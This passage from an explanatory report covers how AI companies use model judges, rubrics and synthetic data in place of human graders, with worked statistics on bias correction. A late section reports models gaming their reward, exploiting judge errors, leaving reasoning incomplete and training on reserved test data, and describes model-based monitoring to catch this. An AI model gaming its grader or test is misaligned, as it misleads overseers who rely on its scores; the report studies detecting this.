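These arrangements give less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised, as Transluce says of its own agreement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI approves those employees in advance, though assessors can ask for others. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to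 deepen its relationships with the assessors.

More money from independent sources would help with part of this. METR (2025) said in late 2025 that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. A levy of 0.1 per cent on operating costs would raise about $34 million a year from Anthropic alone, at its early 2026 rate of spending. An evaluator paid from such a fund wouldn't have to worry about losing a client, but it would still need the company's permission for access unless a law or binding contract guaranteed it.

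## How much of the grading can models take over?

Training produces more answers than people could grade, however much AI companies paid them. In the rubric experiments described earlier, the model in training wrote 16 answers to each request, and a model judge graded every one. A physician spending five minutes on each answer would need 80 minutes per request, and a training run can use thousands of requests.

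AI companies have three main substitutes for human graders. A model judge can compare two outputs and pick the better one. A model can grade any number of answers against a rubric that experts wrote once. Or models can produce synthetic preference data by writing the requests and the answers and choosing the better answers.

### What model judges get wrong

A common fault of model judges is position bias, a tendency to pick whichever answer comes first (or second). *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a test of 14 recent models on 502 two-way choices in research and engineering, notes that many models change their answer when the two options are swapped. Researchers often deal with this by asking the model twice, once in each order, and counting a verdict only if it is right both times.

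This rule lowers the score from guessing. A judge that flipped a coin each time would get 25 per cent, and one that always picked the first answer would get zero. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two papers had more citations. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 5.3 per cent before training, presumably because it nearly always chose the paper in the same position.

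Despite such faults, models can be better graders than most people when the instructions determine the answer. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) compared 73 people with more than 40 configurations of language models at deciding whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 86.2 per cent for a majority vote of the human annotators. Only one person scored higher than Kimi K3, at 95.7 per cent, though each person labelled just 48 comments.

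The people were still useful when they disagreed, because their reasons exposed inconsistencies in Hartmann's categories. Accuracy doesn't measure that contribution, and even perfect sorting would not have fixed the inconsistencies.

### HealthBench

Experts' work can cover more grading when they write rubrics and a model applies them, as in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark.

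Testing a model on all 5,000 conversations, with 11 criteria each, takes about 55,000 verdicts. If a physician needed a minute for each verdict and earned $150 an hour, one test would cost about $137,500. OpenAI uses its GPT-4.1 model as the grader instead, so it can repeat the test whenever it changes a model.

GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' verdicts about as well as they matched one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeats the check with a newer open model, Gemma-4-31B, on 29,511 judgements of whether an answer met a criterion, each labelled by two to five physicians. The measure is macro F1, which gives equal weight to identifying met and unmet criteria, so a grader can't score well by passing everything. A perfect grader scores 1, and a coin flip scores about 0.5 at best. Gemma scored 0.698,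 and the physicians scored 0.672 against one another.

Gemma was therefore slightly closer to a typical physician than another physician was. But 0.672 is not high, so matching it is a modest achievement. A model that misunderstands a criterion also makes the same mistake every time, whereas individual physicians' quirks partly cancel out in an average.

A benchmark's scores also depend on which model does the grading. *MeditronFO* compares its own grades for one of OpenAI's models with the ones OpenAI published. The gap between the two graders' scores varies by type of criterion, so no single adjustment can remove it. Researchers comparing two medical models have to use the same grader for both.

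How a benchmark combines the verdicts also matters. HealthBench lets good points make up for missing ones, whereas *ClinConsensus* requires an answer to reach a threshold. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes a stricter test, PhysicianBench, in which an AI agent works with simulated patient records. The agent succeeds only if a program finds the records in the right state and the agent's reasoning and notes also pass the rubric.

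In 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, with 525 cases based on questions clinicians ask in their work. Its score adjusts for length, since longer answers have more chances to satisfy a criterion and model judges tend to favour them anyway. OpenAI launched it alongside a version of ChatGPT for clinicians and said that GPT-5.4 had beaten physicians who had unlimited time and web access, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI has a conflict of interest, because it designed the test and is promoting the product. The comparison may also penalise physicians for leaving out things a colleague would take for granted.

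### What the same money buys

HealthBench still needed physicians to write the criteria. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well models can be trained without human graders on two simpler tasks, giving helpful replies in a conversation and summarising Reddit posts. The researchers trained copies of three open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on either human or synthetic preference data. Each copy first learned to imitate the preferred answers and then to favour them over the rejected ones.

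Banerjee and colleagues assumed that human data cost $1.30 per comparison, based on an earlier project that had paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 items. To make the synthetic data, they had a small model play a randomly chosen character, write a request and produce two candidate answers. A larger model judged each pair 32 times, with the answers in random order, and the majority verdict decided the winner. This cost about 1 cent per comparison for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries, nearly all of it for the judging.

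They then measured each trained model's win rate, the share of 2,048 test items on which another model judge preferred its answer to one from an existing dataset. The table shows how many comparisons each budget buys. The last column gives the result for Qwen-2.5-7B, which was among the oddest.

| Budget | Human comparisons | Synthetic comparisons (helpfulness) | Qwen's win rate after training on human summary data |
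|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 | 41% |
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | 33% |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,200 | 21% |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | 28% |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | 52% |

Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending for helpfulness and within the first $100 for summaries. More data sometimes made results worse. At $1,000, Olmo-3-7B's helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6 to 79.4 per cent, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent. The gains probably levelled off because every example came from the same small generator and the same judge, so later examples contained little that was new.

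The best human data for helpfulness barely improved the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but human data for summaries never caught up. Qwen could summarise before training, and a few hundred human examples seem to have damaged that ability before thousands more improved it.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried mixtures, spending 95 to 99 per cent of $13,000 on human data and the rest on synthetic data. Synthetic comparisons are so cheap that spending just 10 per cent of the money on them would buy about 14 for every human one. On average, nearly every mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. In summarisation, for example, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate was 72 per cent with synthetic data, 59 per cent with human data and 52 to 56 per cent with the mixtures.

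Combining different kinds of data can still help. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) found that spending less than a tenth of the budget on example answers before training on comparisons improved results on mathematics and similar tests by 15 to 20 per cent.

The quality of the human data varied a lot. One dataset used Reddit votes as a measure of people's preferences, and training on it made all three models worse. Reddit users upvote jokes and early comments as well as helpful ones, and filtering the dataset didn't solve the problem.

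### Would the result hold for experts?

The study used crowdworker prices, and varying the price between $1.00 and $1.60 per comparison made little difference. Expert comparisons can easily cost $100 each. At that price, $13,000 buys 130 comparisons, and about that many had no effect or did harm in these experiments. But the experiments trained a small model to hold a conversation, whereas AI companies hire experts to correct mistakes in models that are already very capable, so the results are a poor guide to how much those corrections are worth. Larger models might also produce better synthetic data and move the plateau.

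Using a model judge to decide the winners is a bigger problem for the summarisation result. Models also chose the winners in the synthetic data, so any preference the two judges shared would favour the synthetic data. The instructions for judging summaries gave no weight to whether a summary captured the poster's voice or read like human writing, which may be where human data helps most.

Two of the study's authors checked the judge on 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time, and the judge's verdicts matched one author's 72 per cent of the time and the other's 76 per cent. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60 per cent of the time (a kappa of 0.21), so their verdicts were a weak standard for testing the judge.

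Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* by using human verdicts for the final test. They trained programs to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Programs trained on about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $28, did better than those trained on 3,800 crowdworker labels, which cost $316.

The wording of the task made a large difference. GPT-5.2's labels had this advantage only when it answered two separate questions: whether a comment was about immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. The researchers had split the task this way because people often disagreed when asked for a single overall verdict. People still had to decide what to ask, and their choice of questions improved both the human and the model labels.

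### Predicting which research idea will work

The substitutes described so far copy human verdicts. A model can also learn from later outcomes, which lets it judge better than the people it replaces. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from AI papers and removed the results. The task was to predict which idea had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper.

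The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and gave it a program that searched for earlier papers. The system was right on 77 per cent of 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent, and other leading models of the time scored about the same.

Wen and colleagues then recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and had five who knew the topic judge each of 45 pairs. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), and the trained system on 29 (64.4 per cent). Choosing the most accurate researcher on each topic after the fact raised the human score to 60 per cent.

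With only 45 pairs, a gap of seven could partly be luck, since it is about 1.5 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. The researchers also spent just nine minutes on each pair. They barely agreed with one another, which is stronger evidence against them. Each researcher matched the majority of the five 75 per cent of the time, but if all five had flipped coins, each would have matched the majority 69 per cent of the time.

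The system may have used shortcuts, such as favouring complicated ideas. Wen and colleagues tested for hundreds of these and found that most had only a slight effect. They also tried the system on 33 comparisons from Si and colleagues' then-unpublished projects, described earlier. It was right on 21, which is encouraging, but 33 comparisons are too few to settle much.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. After training on past benchmark results, an 8-billion-parameter model predicted the better idea 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without such training.

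Newer models also do well at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight AI research problems and had them propose one experiment at a time. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, which isolated the choice of experiments from programming skill. The best expert on each problem needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

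All these tests have a clear measure of success and fairly quick feedback. They are good evidence that models can learn to judge what will work on a benchmark, but they don't test whether the benchmark was worth improving.

### What citations measure

Citations seem to be a way to train models on that broader question. Tong and colleagues built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. They then trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Their best model was right 82.7 per cent of the time, up from 69.7 per cent before training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent without special training, so models may gain most of this ability as they improve generally.

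Tong and colleagues call this ability "scientific taste", but citations measure only part of what people mean by the term. The best evidence comes from the Research Excellence Framework, in which British experts rate universities' research for originality, significance and rigour. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compares these ratings with citation counts, adjusted for field and year, for 87,739 articles. The correlations ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across fields, so citations account for at most a quarter of the variation in ratings in any field.

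The ratings contain errors too. Each expert had about 370 pieces of research to rate in about a year, so the link between citations and real quality may be stronger than these figures suggest. But some panels could consult citation data when their experts disagreed, which would have raised the correlation. No field had a citation count above which every article was excellent.

Citations reflect influence on other scientists better than they reflect the other qualities the experts rated. Work that is careful, original or useful outside science may get fewer citations than it deserves. Researchers also cite papers to refute them, to fill in background or because they know the authors. A model trained on citations therefore learns partly to predict what attracts attention.

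Tong and colleagues' model learned more than which topics and authors are popular, since training still improved its results when both papers came from the same researcher or covered very similar topics. It also correctly predicted, 88.5 per cent of the time, which of two conference papers had the higher review scores. However, reviewers and citing authors may follow the same fashions, so agreement between them doesn't show that either is right.

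There is weaker evidence that such a judge can teach a model to have good ideas. Tong and colleagues used theirs to train a second model, whose proposals beat those of its untrained version 81.5 per cent of the time. Three other language models picked the winners. Nobody carried out the ideas, which matters because in Si and colleagues' experiments, AI ideas looked better than human ones until researchers tried them.

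*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) trains models on which journal accepted each paper, rather than on citations. Journals decide years before most citations appear, but the model then learns from editors and reviewers, who often disagree.

No single standard can represent every researcher's taste. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven researchers in quantum algorithms compare pairs of proposals. Some disagreed about the same pair because one valued a new concept more and another wanted a method with many uses. Fifteen comparisons from each researcher were enough to adapt a general model to these differences. A funding agency could use the same approach to judge proposals by several researchers' tastes instead of the average researcher's.

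### How a few human labels correct many model scores

A model judge doesn't have to be unbiased to be useful. If experts grade a random sample of the same answers, a company can measure how far the judge is off on average and subtract the error. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The estimate is:

$$\hat{\mu} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i}_{\text{mean model score}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - m_j)}_{\text{mean human-minus-model difference}}$$

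Here $m$ is the model's score for an answer, $h$ is the human's score, $N$ is the number of answers the model grades, and $n$ is the number in the human sample. Suppose the model passes 70 per cent of 100,000 answers. An expert grades 200 of them, failing 14 that the model passed and passing 6 that it failed. The mean difference is −8/200, or −4 percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 66 per cent.

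The gain in precision depends on how much the differences vary. When half the answers pass, human pass-or-fail scores have a variance of 0.25. If the judge and the expert disagree on one answer in ten, the differences have a variance of about 0.10. With very many model scores, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the human sample:

$$\frac{0.10}{200} = 0.0005 = \frac{0.25}{500}$$

The 200 labels are therefore worth about 500 labels used alone. If each label takes an expert an hour at $100 an hour, the company pays $20,000 instead of $50,000. But this requires many model scores. With only 2,000, the 200 labels would be worth about 400.

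A poor judge can make the estimate worse. The table assumes that half the answers pass and that the judge errs equally often in both directions. The last column uses a refined method that multiplies the model's scores by a weight between 0 and 1, so that scores that add little information have less effect on the estimate.

| Judge agrees with the expert | 200 labels are worth, simple method | 200 labels are worth, weighted method |
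|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,000 | about 1,050 |
| 90% | 500 | about 560 |
| 80% | 250 | about 310 |
| 70% | about 170 | about 240 |

When a model judge agrees with experts 70 per cent of the time, the simple method does worse than ignoring the judge. The automatic grader for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, agreed with experts about 66 per cent of the time. A judge of similar quality would save very few expert hours on such work. The savings are much larger on narrow criteria, where models and people agree more often.

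The correction also takes the human labels as the truth. If the experts share a misconception, the corrected score will include it.

### Judges that favour their own style

Critics worry that models used as judges give higher scores to text like their own. If so, a company that uses its own model to compare its products with a rival's could mislead itself as well as its customers.

Human labels can correct for this bias, but only if the company takes a separate sample for each model. If a judge overrates its maker's model by 6 points and the rival's by 1, a single correction based on both would subtract 3.5 points from each and leave the false 5-point advantage intact. With 200 labels for each model, the company could correct the two scores separately, at twice the cost.

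Using a judge from another company helps less if models have similar tastes. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) asked models to choose between possible next steps for 19 machine-learning papers. The models sometimes agreed on a direction that the papers' authors had not chosen. The study is small (80 comparisons), and the authors' choices weren't necessarily better. Still, the opinions of a panel of models may be less independent than its size suggests.

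### Models that learn to please the judge

Training makes a judge's mistakes more harmful, because the model gets a reward for finding them. Suppose that a judge wrongly passes only 5 per cent of bad answers. If a model writes 16 bad answers to a request, the chance that at least one gets through is:

$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 56\%$$

The training algorithm then makes answers like that one more likely. Even if the judge made few errors on ordinary answers, the model gradually stops writing them. Mule and colleagues saw a version of this even with known outcomes. When they first tried using reinforcement learning alone to train a model to reason about research ideas, it consistently exploited the reward and left its reasoning incomplete. They fixed this by first training it on examples of complete reasoning.

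Correcting the judge's average score can show when the problem has begun, but it can't solve it, because the algorithm rewards individual answers. If experts grade 200 new answers at intervals during training, and agree with the judge on 90 per cent of them, the gap between their average score and the judge's has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A gap that widens by 7 or 8 points would be a clear sign to stop training and repair the rubric or the judge. The experts have to grade the latest answers, because the judge may still be accurate on the old ones.

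Companies can also look for cheating directly. In *TasteVal*, a model read the full record of every run and flagged suspicious results, and a person confirmed each flag before Jaffe and Sherburn discarded anything. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking progress. This method keeps the human workload small, but people never see the cheating that the model misses.

### When the work is beyond the expert

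Both remedies need people who can tell good work from bad. Wen and colleagues' experts did no better than chance at predicting which research idea would succeed, so 200 of their labels would have been a poor standard for correcting a judge. As models improve, experts will see more work they can't reliably grade.

Later results can replace the expert's opinion when they come quickly enough. Jaffe and Sherburn could measure what an experiment achieved, so they didn't need to ask whether an expert liked it. Results usually come too slowly to help much with a legal strategy or a proposal for a ten-year study. *IdeaTaste* (2026), for example, relies on experts to compare AI research proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The experts marked the AI proposals down most for their chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper. The proposals may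 well have been weak, but experts are also poor at predicting success and may distrust unfamiliar ideas.

A model can also write a critique that helps the expert grade. Finding the one wrong step in a 40-page proof may take days, but checking a claim that line 312 divides by zero takes minutes. The expert doesn't need to know how to write the proof or find the error alone. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in code. Reviewers who used it wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself.

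How much this helps depends on whether the expert can tell real flaws from invented ones. Suppose that an expert alone notices 40 per cent of serious flaws, while a critic model points out 70 per cent, and the expert recognises nine in ten of those as real. If the two miss flaws independently, together they catch:

$$1 - (1 - 0.40)(1 - 0.70 \times 0.90) \approx 78\%$$

If the expert recognises only half of the real flaws the critic points out, the figure falls to 61 per cent. A persuasive critique can also lead an expert to reject a sound answer, and a critic that has the same weaknesses as the first model will miss its worst mistakes. Experts can guard against some of this by recording their own view before they read the critique, as OpenAI's engineers did when they audited SWE-Bench Pro. This takes longer per answer, but the company can see how often the critique changes experts' minds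 and have another expert check those cases.
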